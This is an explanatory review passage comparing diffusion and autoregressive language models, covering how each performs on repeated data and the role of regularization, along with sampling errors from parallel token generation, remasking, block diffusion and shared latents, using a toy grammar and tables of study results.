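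Diffusion models overtake autoregressive models only after a lot of computation. The computation required grew as $U^{2.17}$, where $U$ is the amount of text, so doubling the text multiplied it by about 4.5. Using this formula, the researchers trained a diffusion model with 2.3 billion parameters for 130 passes over 500 million tokens. It beat the best autoregressive model on seven of nine benchmarks. For example, it scored 79.1% against 67.8% on science questions, and 22.3% against 15.1% on predicting the last word of a passage.

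Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same reversal at larger scale. They trained models with a billion parameters on 96 billion tokens in total, varying the number of unique tokens from 0.5 billion to 96 billion. The diffusion models overtook the autoregressive ones when unique text was most limited, but when it was more plentiful, they did not do so before training ended. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion.

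Diffusion models overtook autoregressive models earlier when the models were larger, and slightly later when the text was of higher quality. When trained for 96 passes over a billion different tokens, even the smallest diffusion model, with 1 billion parameters, beat autoregressive models with up to 8 billion. After 480 passes, a diffusion model scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, against 41% for an autoregressive model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge where guessing gives 25%, the diffusion model scored 33% and the autoregressive model 29%.

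Ni and colleagues also trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code. The diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one early in training on one programming benchmark, but only near the end on another. The researchers also showed that diffusion models eventually overfit, using smaller text collections and up to 1,000 passes.

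The small comparison by Vicentino fits this pattern, since the autoregressive model overfitted first. Its loss reached a low of 1.589 after about 4.6 passes over the text, then rose to 1.622 by the end of training, at about 6.6 passes. The diffusion model had 32% more parameters, and each result comes from a single run. The study's diffusion loss also doesn't bound the likelihood, so the comparison shows when each model stopped improving but not which was better.

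### Is masking a form of data augmentation?

Image classifiers often train on cropped, flipped or recolored copies of each picture, so that they can't just memorize the originals. This is called *data augmentation*, and random masking may have the same effect. A text of $L$ tokens has $2^L$ possible patterns of masks, so a diffusion model almost never sees the same input twice. But a diffusion model also uses context on both sides, learns to predict in many orders and usually trains with more computation. To find out which of these features matter, researchers have added some of them to autoregressive models.

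Prabhudesai and colleagues hid some of the input tokens from an autoregressive model, and in other runs randomly dropped some of its attention weights. Neither change lowered its loss. They then trained autoregressive models on each text in its normal order and in shuffled orders. Using more orders lowered the loss and delayed overfitting. With 16 orders, the loss came close to that of a diffusion model, and they concluded that exposure to many orders was a key part of diffusion's advantage.

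Ni and colleagues had more success with masking. Hiding 10% of the input tokens improved their autoregressive model, but it still performed much worse than the diffusion model, and hiding too many tokens ruined its performance. *Dropout*, a standard technique that randomly switches off activations, also helped, but the diffusion model still performed better.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, came to a different conclusion. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. One was an autoregressive model whose input had masks like those of a diffusion model. Two others received no masks but had dropout or stronger *weight decay*, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every training step. The table gives their average accuracy on six benchmarks:

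| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive with masked input | 48.0% |
| Masked diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive with stronger weight decay | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive with dropout | 51.3% |

Comparing the second and third rows tests fairly directly whether two-sided context helps. Both models received masked text, but only the diffusion model could use the tokens on the right. Their benchmark scores and their losses on unseen text were nearly the same, so the right-hand context seems to have added very little.

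It is unclear why masking worked so much better here than in the other two studies. One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues chose a new masking rate for each text, as diffusion training does, whereas Ni and colleagues kept the rate fixed. If half of a model's input is always hidden during training, the model never gets a complete text until it is tested. With a varying rate, some training texts are almost complete.

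### Giving both models enough regularization

The last two rows of the table suggest that the autoregressive models in the earlier comparisons may have had too little *regularization*. Weight decay and dropout are forms of regularization, which discourages a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training data. An autoregressive model with more regularization beat the diffusion model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) finds that the best weight decay for autoregressive models on repeated text is 30 times the usual value.

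Diffusion models depend less on weight decay than autoregressive models do. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which trained models for 96 passes over a billion tokens, removing weight decay made the autoregressive model much worse but hardly changed the diffusion model. This suggests that random masking already provides much of the regularization a diffusion model needs. Comparing the two with the same weak weight decay therefore favors diffusion.

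Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with strong weight decay for both. They used 100 million tokens of web text and three model sizes, and measured these losses on unseen text:

| Training | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, usual weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, usual weight decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
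| Autoregressive, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Autoregressive, strong weight decay and masked copies | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 |

With the usual weight decay, the diffusion models were clearly better, as in the earlier studies. Strong weight decay improved both kinds of model and removed the diffusion models' lead.

This also weakens the idea that diffusion models do better because they use more computation on each text. Ni and colleagues consider this extra computation one of three causes, and estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times the training computation of an autoregressive model to reach its best performance. But the strongly regularized autoregressive models needed only 16 or 32 passes over the text to match diffusion models that were allowed hundreds.

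The table is best read as a tie. Xu and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes together for the autoregressive models, but only transferred the resulting weight decay to the diffusion models. The diffusion losses are also upper bounds, so the true losses may be lower. Wang and colleagues' fitted curves for the standard diffusion model imply that exact scoring lowers the loss by about 0.05 at their largest budget. A similar correction here would leave the two kinds of model almost level at 257 million parameters and put diffusion slightly ahead at 664 million.

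The last row tests whether masking still helps an autoregressive model that already has strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues added a second next-token loss on a partly masked copy $\tilde{x}$ of each text $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}(x) + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}(\tilde{x}).$$

The benefit was small but consistent. Averaged over five random seeds, it grew from 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters to about 0.03 for the two largest models. For text collections of 200 to 400 million tokens, the researchers estimate that the masked copies helped about as much as 30% more text would have. They also report a gain of 10 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but this is weak evidence because the model without masked copies scored 45%, worse than guessing.

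The masked copies helped most where the preceding text was unusual, with rare names, mixed alphabets or broken words. The correct next token there was often ordinary, such as "and" or a closing parenthesis. This fits the researchers' explanation that masking makes the model rely less on peculiar details of the context, which help it memorize a text but not predict a new one.

### Does any of this show better learning of hierarchy?

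These experiments measure total loss and benchmark scores, which can improve when a model learns more words, more facts or more about how phrases fit together. They therefore don't show how much of the diffusion models' gains on repeated text comes from learning hierarchy. The theory of random grammars makes separate predictions for each level of the tree, but nobody has broken down these gains by level.

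Delayed memorization could explain the whole advantage. Favero and colleagues found that diffusion models trained on random grammars learn rules before they start to copy training strings, so anything that postpones copying leaves more time to learn the rules near the root. A diffusion model could therefore learn more of the hierarchy over many passes, even if it learned no more than an autoregressive model each time it saw an example. Strong weight decay might give an autoregressive model the same extra time.

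The results on fresh text avoid this problem because no text is repeated. If diffusion models needed fewer examples for each additional level of structure, their loss might fall faster with more training. In the fits by Wang and colleagues, loss scales as computation to the power −0.062 for autoregressive models and −0.066 for the standard diffusion model with exact scoring. The diffusion model's loss does fall slightly faster, but the fits use a single seed and relate loss to computation rather than to the amount of text.

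The experiment with shuffled orders comes closest to testing the learning signal, since predicting a text in 16 orders requires a model to use dependencies that a left-to-right model never has to use directly. But the shuffled copies also delayed overfitting, and the autoregressive models were trained with only the usual weight decay. Repeating the experiment with well-tuned weight decay would show whether the model learns anything from the additional orders or whether they only keep it from memorizing the text.

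## Does the learned structure survive generation?

A masked diffusion model with exact predictions can still generate invalid strings such as ccbb if it draws several tokens at once. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) gives the English example "she sell", which takes one word from "she sells" and the other from "they sell". The model can avoid such errors by drawing one token per run of the network, as an autoregressive model does, but it then loses its main practical advantage, speed.

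### What a perfect model gets wrong

Suppose a masked diffusion model has learned the four-token grammar perfectly and starts from four masks. At every position, a, b and c are equally likely. If the sampler draws all four tokens at once, it produces each of the 81 possible strings equally often, and 24 of them (about 30%) are valid. If it draws one token at a time and runs the network again after each draw, every string it produces is valid, because any token that would break a rule has probability zero.

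Between these extremes, the result depends on which tokens the sampler draws together:

| Order of drawing | Runs of the network | Valid strings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four at once | 1 | 30% | 3.00 |
| Tokens 1 and 2, then 3 and 4 | 2 | 36% | 2.91 |
| Tokens 1 and 3, then 2 and 4 | 2 | 76% | 2.40 |
| Tokens 1 and 3, then 2, then 4 | 3 | 100% | 2.22 |
| One at a time | 4 | 100% | 2.21 |

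Tokens 1 and 2 have the same parent, and three of their nine combinations are never valid, so drawing them together can produce invalid strings. Tokens 1 and 3 have different parents, and every combination of them occurs in some valid string. With three runs, drawing these two together produces only valid strings, but their frequencies are slightly off. For example, strings with a first and c third appear 1 time in 9 instead of 1 in 12.

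### Fluent text needs fewer runs than correct text

The last column of the table uses a definition from Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*. If $q$ is the true distribution and $p$ is the distribution of the generated strings, the *token error rate* is the perplexity

$$\mathrm{TER}(p) = 2^{\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{|x|}\right]},$$

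where $|x|$ is the length of the string. It is roughly the number of tokens that remain plausible at each position. The *sequence error rate* is the share of generated strings that are invalid:

$$\mathrm{SER}(p) = 1 - \sum_{x:\, q(x)>0} p(x).$$

A low perplexity does not guarantee that the generated strings are valid. Drawing tokens 1 and 3 and then 2 and 4 gives a perplexity only 8% above the ideal, but nearly a quarter of the strings are invalid.

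Feng and colleagues prove that the gap widens with length. For languages in which each token depends only on the previous $n-1$ tokens, about $(n-1)/\epsilon^n$ runs bring the logarithm of the perplexity to within a small multiple of $\epsilon$ of the best value, apart from any error in the model's predictions. For long enough texts, this number doesn't depend on length. To show that the number of runs needed for correct strings can grow with length, they construct a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token from each, with 16 visible symbols. After $CL$ runs, where $L$ is the length and $C$ is a constant, more than half of the generated strings are still invalid, so the number of runs has to grow at least in proportion to the length.

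The results are compatible because errors that are rare in short stretches become likely over a long text. If a sampler breaks a rule in 1% of ten-token stretches, its text is almost as fluent as correct text, but 63% of its 1,000-token texts contain an error. To keep this share from rising as texts get longer, the sampler has to make fewer errors per token, which means drawing fewer tokens at a time.

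The negative result is a worst case, so some hierarchies may need fewer runs. It applies to a sampler that fills in positions at random and never changes a token afterward.

Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. They trained both kinds of model on a million strings of up to 512 tokens from randomly chosen languages. The diffusion models reached roughly the perplexity of the autoregressive models in about 64 sampling steps. Their share of invalid strings fell much more slowly, and some errors remained after 2,048 steps, while the autoregressive models made none. The remaining errors needn't come from poor learning. If each of 512 tokens appears at a random step out of 2,048, about 64 pairs of tokens still appear at the same step.

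On real text, a diffusion model matched the perplexity of GPT-2 Medium using 32 runs to generate 1,024 tokens. On school mathematics problems, where one wrong token can make the answer wrong, a diffusion model's accuracy fell sharply when it used fewer runs than tokens.

### Free order adds no power by itself

Unlike autoregressive models, masked diffusion models can fill positions in parallel and choose the order in which they fill them. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2025) separates the effects of these two abilities.

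Parallel generation increases speed. Given enough spare positions for intermediate results, a masked diffusion model can solve a problem in about as many runs as the best parallel algorithm needs steps. For context-free languages of the kind random grammars produce, about $\log^2 n$ runs are enough for an input of $n$ tokens. *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen, 2025) proves a similar result for sampling. A diffusion model can generate any distribution that a circuit with $d$ layers can generate, in $d$ runs, using one position for each element of the circuit. This is consistent with the negative result of Feng and colleagues, whose model has no spare positions. With spare positions, a model can first write down random choices and then derive the visible tokens from them.

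To isolate the effect of order, Yang and colleagues compare two models that each generate one token per run. Both use a transformer that reads in all directions, with masks filling the positions still to come. One model may fill positions in any order, while the other must work from left to right. Yang and colleagues prove that the left-to-right model can imitate the other by writing each position followed by its token. To fill in cabb in the order 2, 3, 1, 4, it would write "2 a 3 b 1 c 4 b". This requires up to twice as many tokens and a fixed number of additional layers, plus a final step that moves the tokens to their proper places. Free order therefore adds no computational power when parallelism and architecture are controlled for.

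The theorem is about what a network can compute with some setting of its weights. It doesn't cover how much data the network needs to find that setting, or how much harder it is to train on random orders. Order can therefore still matter in practice, as it did in Kim and colleagues' Sudoku experiments, although an autoregressive model taught a solving order did almost as well there.

### What revision adds

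Neither kind of model normally erases what it has written, so every intermediate result takes up space permanently, and a hard problem can require an impractically long text. Yang and colleagues extend masked diffusion so that it can also turn a token back into a mask, insert a mask, or delete one. They prove that the extended model needs only as much space as the algorithm it carries out uses at one time. With text of polynomial length, it can solve problems that ordinary masked diffusion and autoregressive models are believed unable to solve.

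Their clearest example is the *two-sided Dyck language*, the set of bracket strings that can be reduced to nothing by repeatedly deleting adjacent matching brackets. The brackets can match in either order, so ")(" is as valid as "()". A model that can insert tokens generates these strings easily by placing a random bracket anywhere and then inserting its match beside it. The string is valid after each pair is added, and the model can produce every valid string this way.

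The task is harder for an autoregressive model. Any sequence of brackets can begin a valid string, but the model may stop only when everything so far cancels, so it has to detect when that happens. Yang and colleagues prove that, with at least two types of bracket, no transformer of fixed depth can generate exactly the valid strings at every length. The proof relies on a common assumption in complexity theory, $\mathrm{TC}^0 \neq \mathrm{NC}^1$, which says that circuits of fixed depth, even with majority gates, can't compute everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can.

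The result applies to models that write the string directly, without intermediate reasoning, and it sets no limit for short strings. The advantage comes from insertion, so it does not extend to ordinary masked diffusion, which has similar trouble because it must fix in advance how many tokens go between two partners.

Jiang and colleagues give an example in which revision helps without insertion. The task is to generate random strings of a's and b's with an even number of b's. If any token is hidden, the others look like independent coin flips, so separate predictions don't reflect the rule, and drawing all the tokens at once gives a valid string only half the time.

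A model that can revise its tokens can generate a string with an even number of b's in two runs. It first draws a random draft of a's and b's. It then replaces all the tokens at once, writing b where a draft token differs from the next one and a where the two match, with the last token compared with the first. These comparisons end at the letter they started from, so the letter changes an even number of times and the number of b's is always even. Jiang and colleagues prove that a fixed number of runs isn't enough for a model that can neither remask nor revise. Such a model would need spare positions for the draft.

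### How strong is the Sudoku evidence?

Yang and colleagues also trained their extended model on Sudoku, where it can guess, notice a contradiction and erase the guess. They compare it with the best results of Kim and colleagues:

| Model | Parameters | Training puzzles | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, taught a solving order | 42 million | 1.8 million | 87.18% |
| Masked diffusion, largest margin first | 6 million | 1.8 million | 89.49% |
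| Masked diffusion with remasking | 1.2 million | 100 | 99.28% |

Each of the last model's 100 training puzzles came with the full record of a backtracking solver, which showed what to write and what to erase at each step. These records contained about 25,000 steps per puzzle, or 2.5 million in total. The other two models didn't train on such records, so the apparent 18,000-fold reduction in data isn't a like-for-like comparison. The experiment is good evidence that a small network can learn to backtrack if it can erase and is trained on examples of backtracking. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from erasing and how much from the detailed supervision.

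In a closer comparison, an autoregressive model and an editing model both learned to follow the same procedure for disconnecting two nodes in a graph by removing as few edges as possible. The autoregressive model was right 90.3% of the time on graphs with four nodes but 0.3% of the time with six, while the editing model stayed above 99.9% with up to ten nodes. However, the autoregressive model had to write out every edit, which took about 2,100 tokens for six nodes, compared with 114 for the editing model.

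### Remasking and random replacements

The large diffusion models of 2026 use some of these ideas. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes how ordinary masked diffusion, like autoregressive generation, cannot change a token after choosing it. A remasking sampler turns some of the chosen tokens back into masks, so the network can predict them again with more context. If the network has written "she sell", the sampler can mask "sell" and the network can then predict "sells".

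Kuleshov and colleagues report the effect of remasking on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, with 1 as the best score. With remasking, the score rose from 0.40 at 1,024 runs to 0.66 at 4,096. Ordinary masked diffusion scored 0.04 and an autoregressive model 0.76. The size of the improvement may depend on the setup, because an ordinary masked diffusion model scored 0.74 in Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues (2026), *DiLaDiff*.

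Google's DiffusionGemma instead trains on text in which random tokens replace the originals. It must treat every visible token as possibly wrong, so it can revise any position at any step. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, models of this type generate faster, but masked models usually train faster and reach a better perplexity. A designer may accept slightly worse predictions to get a sampler that can correct its mistakes.

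### Generating block by block

Block diffusion, which generates text one short block at a time, is another remedy. In *Nemotron-Labs-TwoTower*, Reda, Kamalu and colleagues (2026) built such a model from two copies of an autoregressive model with 30 billion parameters. One copy stays unchanged and reads the text so far, while the other learns to fill in the next 16 tokens. The system keeps 98.7% of the original model's average benchmark score and generates text 2.42 times as fast.

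Within a block, the system accepts a token only if its probability is above 0.8, and leaves the rest masked for a later run. This reduces disagreements without eliminating them, and avoids the worst ones. If the four-token model had to fill in c??b, a would have a probability of 2/3 in each gap, so the rule wouldn't accept both letters at once. In practice, the system accepts the most tokens in the first run, and usually fills positions on the left first. Reda and colleagues suggest that this order comes from the autoregressive model it was adapted from. With a lower threshold, the system generates more than three times as fast as the original model, but quality drops further.

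They also kept one trained network fixed and changed only the size of the blocks during generation. It had trained on blocks of 16. Its accuracies, in percent, were:

| Block size in generation | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.4 | 90.3 | 73.1 |
| 16 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 76.4 |
| 32 | 78.2 | 61.7 | 33.6 |
| 64 | 78.1 | 2.2 | 19.9 |

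The trained network was the same in every row, but it could no longer produce correct solutions with blocks of 64. This could be because it sampled tokens together, because it was never trained on blocks that long, or both. When Reda and colleagues used the same block size for training and generation, increasing it from 32 to 128 tokens lowered the mathematics score only from 80.6% to 75.7%.

### A shared latent

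Lemercier and colleagues address the lack of coordination directly. Their system first generates a set of continuous vectors that describe the whole text, and then fills in the tokens by masked diffusion with these vectors as additional input. If $z$ stands for the vectors, the distribution of the finished text $x$ given the partly masked text $x_t$ becomes

$$p(x \mid x_t) = \int p(z) \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_t, z)\, dz.$$

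The tokens are still independent given $z$, but they all depend on the same $z$, so they can be consistent with each other.

In the four-token grammar, suppose $z$ specifies the two level-1 latents, such as AB. Drawing all four tokens at once still gives only 36% valid strings, because nothing coordinates the two tokens within each pair. But two runs are now enough to sample exactly. The first draws tokens 1 and 3, which are independent once the latents are known, and the second draws tokens 2 and 4, which are then fully determined. Without $z$, the same two runs gave 76% valid strings. The hidden symbols that help a network learn the grammar can therefore also help it generate several tokens at once.

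The vectors in the real system come from an encoder trained on web text, and nobody has shown that they correspond to a grammar. Lemercier and colleagues noticed, however, that adding a little noise to them sometimes replaced words with synonyms. With 1,024 runs for 1,024 tokens, the vectors lowered perplexity, as measured by GPT-2 Large, from 90.5 to 62.9, compared with 14.8 for human text. With only 64 runs, the system still beat ordinary masked diffusion with 1,024 and was about seven times as fast. A shortened version generates the vectors in 5 steps instead of 200, with slightly lower quality. Repetitive text can also lower this kind of perplexity, but the MAUVE score improved too, from 0.74 to 0.82.

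### Telling the two kinds of error apart

Errors that disappear when a model draws fewer tokens at a time, with the same weights, come from sampling, while any that remain when it draws one token at a time come from its predictions. Kuleshov and colleagues observe that diffusion models can often give a good answer slowly but not quickly, which suggests that the weights already contain the knowledge needed.

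When Lemercier and colleagues computed the shared latent vectors from real text and gave them to the token model, perplexity fell from 62.9 to 41.6 with the same number of runs. Much of the remaining error therefore came from a part of the system that hadn't fully learned which vectors occur in real text, so drawing tokens more slowly wouldn't correct it.

When researchers judge a diffusion model by the share of valid strings it generates, they also need to separate sampling errors from what the network failed to learn. Favero and colleagues used 1,000 noise levels for short strings from random grammars, so the errors they counted probably reflect what the network had learned. With a much faster sampler, the same network would have broken more grammar rules and appeared to need more training data.
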